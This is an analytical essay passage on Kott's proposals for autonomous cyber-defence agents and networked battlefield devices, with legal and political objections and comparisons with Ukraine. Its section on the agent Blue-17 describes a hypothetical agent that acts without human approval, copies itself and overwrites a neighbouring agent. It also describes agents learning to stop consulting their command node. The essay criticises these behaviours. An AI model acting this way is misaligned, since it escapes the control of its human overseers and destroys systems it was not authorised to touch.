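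Kott's agent may copy itself to another computer only under "exceptional and well-specified conditions", and only within a friendly network. Security specialists had already rejected proposals for "good viruses" that spread by themselves to repair computers. Kott replies that his agent isn't a virus, because it spreads only to authorised, cooperating machines, and that most of the usual worries don't apply in military settings. The second point is weak, because an army has at least as much to lose as a company if a program spreads where it shouldn't.

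*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* follows an imaginary agent, Blue-17, through an attack:

1. Blue-17 detects suspicious activity by a piece of malware, Red-35, and sends its command node a request for instructions. It splits the message into fragments and disguises them as ordinary traffic.
2. No answer comes, so it asks two neighbouring agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23. Again it hears nothing in time.
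3. It acts alone. Because it is not confident in its diagnosis, it isolates Red-35 in a honeypot and watches what the attacker does.
4. A late reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid digital signature. Blue-17 rejects the message, quarantines Blue-23 and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

The last step goes beyond Kott's rule, since Blue-17 destroys software on someone else's device. It also relies on weak evidence, because Blue-17 first infers that Blue-23 "may be compromised" and then treats it as compromised without learning anything new. An enemy who forged a message from a healthy Blue-23 would produce the same invalid signature, and could use such forgeries to make friendly agents wipe one another.

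The article acknowledges the danger of uncontrolled spread, citing the Morris worm and Stuxnet, which both spread further than their makers intended. Its suggested safeguards include requiring several devices to approve each copy, which they could not do if jamming had cut them off, and a rule that makes an agent delete itself outside its intended network.

An agent that never leaves its own computer can still do harm. Kott admits that it may "break" the friendly computer, disable important software or corrupt data, and says that commanders must weigh this against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. That judgement is harder when there are many devices. If 100,000 devices each carried an agent that wrongly disabled its host once in a thousand days, the force would lose 100 devices a day to its own defences. Many agents might also fail at once, because they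 would share code. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

Working examples have been modest. The most concrete one in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) is an experiment at Purdue University. Researchers put a defensive agent on a small drone, then attacked the drone with malicious code and altered hardware. The agent detected a variety of attacks and took over the controls to recover. A NATO research group that Kott chaired planned to compare agents with experienced human defenders, and later to test whether several agents together could solve a problem that none could solve alone. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes a prototype that could respond to an attack but relied on another program for the difficult job of detecting it.

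### Control that is "often impossible"

Kott's 2018 design lets a human controller "fully observe, direct and modify the actions of the agent," but Kott acknowledges that such control "is often impossible", mainly because communications are intermittent. So the agent would obey people whenever they can reach it and otherwise act alone. An enemy can cut off that contact by jamming the link, which removes the human supervisor as well as the human expert.

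The paper is also unclear about which decisions people should keep. It says that direct control of intelligent things will become impossible or be limited to deciding "whether to take a specific destructive action". Yet the agent deletes software, which is a destructive action, without asking for human approval.

By 2023 Kott had a different argument, which would apply even with a perfect radio link. He calls the agent "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw", but thinks having a person supervise it and step in when needed is unlikely to help. He compares the supervisor to the passenger in a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road. The passenger, out of practice and not fully alert, will probably do worse than the car by grabbing the wheel. In cyber-defence people are at a greater disadvantage because events are too fast and too numerous for them to follow.

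Kott wants designers to influence the agent before deployment by setting its goals, choosing its training data and testing its behaviour. During operations, supervisors watch how it behaves and can change its goals and constraints or give it new examples to learn from. Kott also allows for rare cases in which the agent should contact a person, switch to a fail-safe mode or destroy itself.

The argument is convincing for decisions that take a fraction of a second, such as blocking a connection. It is less convincing for overwriting a neighbouring device's software, which can often wait and may be hard to undo. A commander could let agents isolate a suspect device on their own but require a person's approval to erase it. Suspect devices would then stay out of use until the link returns, which would be unacceptable in some battles. Changing an agent's goals also needs a working link, so during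 heavy jamming the only human influence left is whatever the designers built in.

Learning could also lead an agent to stop consulting its command node. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* suggests rewarding agents for successful actions, and warns that Blue-17 must not learn that requests to its command node are "generally fruitless". But if the node rarely answers and waiting gives the malware more time, an agent rewarded only for beating malware would learn just that. Designers would have to reward the request itself, or require it with a rule that learning cannot change.

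### Weapons and the missing ban

Kott treats weapons separately. His 2018 paper says that munitions "will not be autonomous" and that soldiers will control them, although Boing Boing's *Internet of Battle Things* (2018) described his devices as acting on intelligence "sometimes with lethal force". Kott makes an exception for defensive devices, such as systems that protect a vehicle by shooting down incoming missiles. He assumes that combatants will comply with a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". That standard requires a person to have enough time, information and power to decide on a use of force. He adds that nobody can predict what other countries will do.

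In his other 2018 paper, on cyber defence, Kott describes munitions with much more freedom. He forecasts that in 2035 to 2050 they will recognise moving targets in cluttered surroundings, dodge countermeasures and divide "multiple authorized targets" among themselves. Most of them will attack enemy munitions and sensors. The two papers are partly consistent if "authorized" means that a person approves the targets and the munitions do the rest. But then control depends on how carefully that person can check each target, and Kott expects human attention to be the scarcest resource on the battlefield.

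The ban Kott assumed did not exist in 2018 and still doesn't. A week-long UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking for two more years and, according to WNYC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the countries left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations among the 128 countries, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

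American opposition matters for Kott's forecast because he relied on Pentagon policy to restrain American weapons whatever other countries did. That policy is looser than a ban. The Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons, issued in January 2023, required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and senior officials' review of some kinds of weapon before development and again before fielding. A commander could arguably exercise such judgment when launching a weapon, without approving each target it attacks. Governments could still agree on a treaty before 2035, but as of late 2026 they have not even agreed to negotiate one.

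### What AI lacked in 2018

Kott wrote in 2018 that the intelligence his battlefield machines needed was "far beyond the current state of AI". The advances he asked for included dialogue with soldiers, learning from few examples, low power consumption and distributed reasoning. Progress since then has been very uneven.

Dialogue has advanced the most. Kott thought the question-answering programs of the time worked well on stable, accurate material such as encyclopedias, but could not handle fast-changing data or hold a sustained conversation. Language models can now converse at length. The 2026 framework for giving IoBT devices orders in plain English also works from current data, which addresses much of the problem of fast-changing data, but it does not address false data, which Kott listed as part of the same difficulty.

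Learning from a few examples is now partly possible. In 2018 image-recognition software typically needed large collections of labelled pictures, whereas soldiers might have only a handful of unlabelled video clips, mostly of rubble. Kott and Stump hoped for "meta-learning", in which a system learns how to learn and then adapts to a new task in perhaps a single step. Large language models do something close to this when they learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Kott also wanted machines to recognise examples that the enemy had planted, and researchers were still proposing defences against false sensor data in 2026.

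Small, low-power hardware now handles narrow tasks, such as the border-fence detection in the 2025 Pretoria survey, but directing a battle takes much more computing. Kott had ruled out sending heavier work to distant computers because the enemy would interfere with the link. The Army's own research alliance tried this approach nonetheless, and the U.S. Army's *New method accelerates AI decision making* reports a way to compress battlefield data much further than before so that remote machines can process it. Shorter transmissions help when a link is weak or intermittent, but not when jamming has cut it completely.

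Distributed reasoning, in which many machines divide up a job without a central controller, has produced the fewest results in IoBT research. In 2018 commercial work rarely went beyond single vehicles in friendly surroundings. Kott and Stump describe one method that needs very little communication. Each machine decides at random whether to join a task, with a probability that depends on how many machines the task needs. If a task needs 20 of 200 drones, each joins with a probability of one in ten. On average 20 will join, and usually between 12 and 28, without anyone tracking individual drones. More complicated cooperation is still mostly theoretical, and the 2025 proposal for sharing devices among allies depends on a central controller, which an enemy could try to cut off.

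## Objections to the vision and the test of its forecast

Kott himself raised the problems of jamming, deception and weak AI. In April 2018, the technology blog Boing Boing criticised his paper of that year for leaving out politics. Boing Boing responded to Kott directly, whereas the legal scholars who worry about civilians mostly write about military technology in general.

### The political cost of war

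According to Boing Boing, American wars often end because Americans grow sick of losing their children. Long-range weapons and private contractors had already weakened this pressure in Afghanistan and the Middle East by keeping the official death toll low. Robots would weaken it further, because their owners would risk money rather than lives. The company that replaced each destroyed robot could also spend part of its profit on lobbying for more war. America's enemies, who are usually poorer, would still have to send people, and many of them would die with little effect on American opinion.

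A reader on Boing Boing's forum doubted that this cycle could last, since taxpayers fund it and would notice their public services shrinking. Another replied that a few companies collect the gains while millions of people share the losses, so the companies will always fight harder than any single voter. (This commenter also cited $6.5 trillion of Pentagon "accounting fraud", but that figure refers to undocumented bookkeeping adjustments. It is more than ten times the annual defence budget, so it cannot be stolen money.) A third commenter suggested that the robots might need no extra funding. Replacing 10% of 1.25 million personnel, at $100,000 each, would free $12.5 billion a year for machines, and taxpayers would see no increase to protest.

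The war in Afghanistan partly supports the argument. It lasted almost two decades, and few American soldiers died in its later years. But it did end, so low casualties may prolong a war without making it permanent.

The best reply comes from Kott's own text. Boing Boing describes his battlefield as gadgets plus "a small rump of people who oversee and maintain them", but Kott describes soldiers under extreme physical and mental stress working with machines in dispersed teams. Kott and Stump also describe the two fighting side by side. Such an army would still lose people, though perhaps fewer. Kott also assumes a technically sophisticated enemy, while Boing Boing is writing about poor insurgents. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an army that builds robots to fight a rich enemy can also use them against a poor one, a possibility Kott's papers don't address.

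A defender of robots could add that saving soldiers' lives is good, and that Boing Boing's reasoning would also count against body armour. But soldiers in body armour are still in the war, and voters still worry about them.

Boing Boing also claims that Kott's machines will end up "dealing out death untouched by human hands". This is a misreading, since soldiers control the munitions in his paper. Kott does expect autonomous agents to carry out most cyberattacks and most cyber-defence, and Boing Boing seems to have confused these agents with the weapons. The political argument doesn't depend on this mistake, because a robot that fires only with a distant soldier's approval keeps that soldier just as safe as an autonomous one would.

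### Borrowed devices as targets

Wilson and Donnelly (2026), in *AI, Urban Warfare and Cyber Warfare*, write about the "Internet of Military Things" and do not cite Kott, but their main objection applies to his proposal to use a city's own devices. It concerns distinction, the law-of-war rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. They argue that an army makes the whole city a potentially valid target when it relies on 5G towers, traffic cameras and the power grid. Attacks meant to disable the army would then also hit the systems that hospitals and water treatment depend on.

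Calling "the whole city" a target goes too far. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, an object becomes a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. The treaty also forbids bombarding separate targets across a city as if they were one. The United States has not ratified the protocol but uses a similar definition of a military target. A borrowed camera could therefore become a target while the one next door remained protected.

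That reply works less well for the network proposed in 2016, because devices would join and leave it automatically and the enemy couldn't reliably tell which cameras the army was using at a given moment. A power station also can't be split into military and civilian halves.

Wilson and Donnelly would disconnect water, sewage and hospital power from the internet and fit them with "data diodes", hardware that lets data flow out but not in. Operators could still monitor a pumping station remotely, but an intruder could not hijack it by sending commands. An army could still use the outgoing data, though, and military use puts the station's protection in doubt.

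People can lose their protection too. In Ukraine, civilians report Russian troops through chatbots, and software combines their reports with satellite images to find targets. Wilson and Donnelly ask whether this turns civilians into combatants. It doesn't, but civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack while they do so, and reporting a target's position can count as direct participation. A resident whose doorbell camera an army secretly taps has not taken part and stays protected. But the enemy may not be able to tell the two apart, so secretly using civilians' devices exposes them to a risk that the Ukrainian volunteers at least chose.

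### Surveillance of residents

The network proposed in 2016 must identify neutral civilians' activities and predict their intentions, so its design includes watching them. Lahmann (2022), in *The Future Digital Battlefield and Challenges for Humanitarian Protection*, a Geneva Academy working paper on digital warfare in general, argues that armies have already begun to create "ecosystems of constant military surveillance". These ecosystems combine drone and satellite images with phone data and social-media activity. Newer sensors include lasers that identify people from far away by their heartbeats and devices that exploit phones' Bluetooth signals.

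Lahmann also warns that more machine learning and more communication links give attackers more ways in. Kott would agree, but the consequence for residents is worse than he describes, because if the enemy is inside the network, both armies can read what one of them has collected about the neighbourhood.

The law offers residents little help so far. *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection* (2023), about a book that NATO's cyber-defence centre commissioned, describes armies developing facial recognition and mass data analysis despite a "legal vacuum". The book examines possible protections in both the law of war and human-rights law.

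The strongest argument on the other side is that information can also save civilians. Attackers have a duty to check their targets and take precautions, and phone signals from a basement might reveal 30 people sheltering under a building that looked empty. The Lieber Institute's *Privacy vs. Precaution in Future Armed Conflict* weighs personal privacy against this need for "highly private data about persons". The argument justifies checking a building before a strike, but it is a much weaker case for recording everyone's movements for months to predict what they intend.

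Technology may resolve some of the conflict. In *Implications of Privacy & Security Research for the Upcoming Battlefield of Things*, Fritsch and Fischer-Hübner imagine connected soldiers and autonomous systems 25 years ahead and ask which current research on privacy and security would apply. Kott and his co-authors already wanted devices to filter their data before sending it, so that soldiers and machines could handle the volume. A camera that transmits "six people, one truck" also reveals less about the people than one that transmits video, although whoever controls the software could switch the video back on.

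### Accountability and speed

Suppose an AI system mistakes a shape for a weapon and recommends a strike on a school, and a commander approves it. Wilson and Donnelly argue that nobody may be criminally responsible. Criminal liability requires a guilty mind, which software lacks. The programmer is too remote from the strike, and the commander can claim to have acted on the best intelligence available. Kott's rule that soldiers control munitions doesn't solve this, because a person approved this strike too. His network may even strengthen the commander's excuse, since machines would have discarded almost all the data before the commander saw any.

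The gap is narrower than Wilson and Donnelly suggest. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no one had a guilty mind. Some courts also accept recklessness, which could cover a commander who knew that the system often made mistakes and approved its targets without checking them. But victims usually struggle to get compensation from a foreign state.

Their main example of speed is the Gospel, an Israeli system that recommended about 100 targets a day in Gaza, where older methods had produced 50 a year. They add that operators sometimes approved a target in as little as 20 seconds, but the press reports behind that figure concerned Lavender, a different Israeli system that marked people. Nor does a list of 100 targets a day force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. One officer on an eight-hour shift could spend almost five minutes on each target, and ten officers could spend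 48 minutes. The army could have slowed down by assigning more people or striking fewer targets.

More staff would not help when automated systems fight each other. Wilson and Donnelly fear a "flash war", in which two countries' automatic defences escalate before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs have crashed markets within minutes. They propose a circuit breaker that pauses all offensive operations above a threshold, such as 50 cyberattacks per second, until a person has reviewed the situation. An enemy who learned the threshold could launch 51 attacks per second to halt the other side's offensive. Kott allows his cyber-defence agent to destroy software only on its own computer, a limit that is harder to exploit. However, he also expects other programs to attack enemy systems, and he sets no such limit for them.

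### How well military forecasts have done

Kott has also tested whether forecasts like his own tend to come true. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They extracted 81 statements from sources ranging from a news magazine to a novel by an Army intelligence officer. One was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true".

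The mean score was 0.76. Predictions about information technologies (sensing, cyberwarfare and command) averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about physical technologies such as weapons and vehicles. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar pattern, with about 80% correct for computers and communications and less than half in other fields.

This is encouraging for the IoBT, which is mainly an information technology. Some of the 81 predictions resemble it, such as nets of ground sensors linked to drones at various altitudes, or networks that extend to individual soldiers.

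But 0.87 is not the probability that the 2016 forecast will come true. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, if a company offered the system for sale, or if someone was using it, even experimentally. They left out wider adoption because it depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. That is sensible for a study of technology, but the 2016 article's forecast of a "dominant presence in warfare" is about adoption. One successful sensor network on a test range could meet the study's standard without making that forecast true.

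A commenter on Boing Boing's forum gave Future Combat Systems as an example of the difference. It was an American plan to connect new vehicles, drones, robots and ground sensors in one network. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009, after the Army had spent about $18 billion.

Kott and Perconti also didn't count the technologies that the forecasters failed to predict. They call this a "far more profound limitation" than the vagueness of the old forecasts, because a country can lose a war to a weapon it did not foresee.

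The study may also be biased, since Perconti directed the Army Research Laboratory, Kott was its chief scientist, and all ten assessors worked for the Army, which uses such forecasts to plan its research. But some of their choices made the test harder. They scored the predictions two years before the deadline and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". They also kept predictions that contradict each other. The nine statements about direct-fire weapons include two that lasers or electromagnetic guns will be available on aircraft and two that they won't, so that category, which scored 0.50, could not have scored much above 0.78.

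### An early test in Ukraine

The 2016 forecast is for 2036 at the earliest, but the war in Ukraine offers an early test. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. For 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through video goggles. Ukraine also had a network of nearly 10,000 acoustic sensors by mid-2024, according to James Hecker, then the commander of US air forces in Europe. The sensors cost about $500 each and direct gun crews towards incoming drones. In one raid, Hecker said, the crews shot down 80 of 84 drones.

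These numbers are far below a million things per square kilometre, the density that the 2016 article set as a research target and that Kott called "not an unreasonable expectation" two years later. Ukraine's acoustic network has about one sensor per 60 square kilometres. The planned drone purchases average about 12,300 a day, or one new drone a day for every two square kilometres of a strip 20 kilometres deep along a 1,200-kilometre front. Counting phones and other civilian devices would narrow the gap, but most of the front runs through farmland and small towns rather than a megacity.

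| Feature of the 2016 vision | Ukraine in 2024–2025 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of devices that sense and act | Millions of drones, thousands of acoustic sensors | Yes, at much lower density |
| An enemy who attacks the network | Constant jamming, repeated hacking | Yes |
| Use of civilians' devices | Residents send reports by phone | Partly, with the owners' consent |
| Information condensed for each user | Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield | Partly |
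| Machines that plan and act together | Small groups of drones | Barely |
| A network that manages itself | Soldiers and engineers run it | No |

Watling and Reynolds also estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, and jamming was one of the main reasons. Both armies responded with drones that avoid radio jamming by sending their signals through a thin optical fibre, which unwinds behind them for ten kilometres or more. Kott and colleagues had predicted the jamming, but they expected military data to travel several kilometres by radio before reaching a fibre. Their forecast missed the fibre-optic drone, and Kott and Perconti's study leaves out misses of this kind.

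Other parts of the vision are still in development. *Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors for Soldier Health Monitoring* (2026) describes CAPSARII, a European research project on wearable health sensors for soldiers. Its designers want the system to work within the IoBT and process data locally, so that commanders still get timely information when the network is unreliable.

The largest gap between the forecast and the war in Ukraine is in cooperation between machines. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in combat more than 100 times, usually to coordinate three drones. Most other attack drones still had a pilot each. Networked weapons came to dominate the war about ten years before the forecast's earliest date, but they took up the full attention of thousands of soldiers. In 2016, Kott and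 his coauthors thought an army could not spare that attention.
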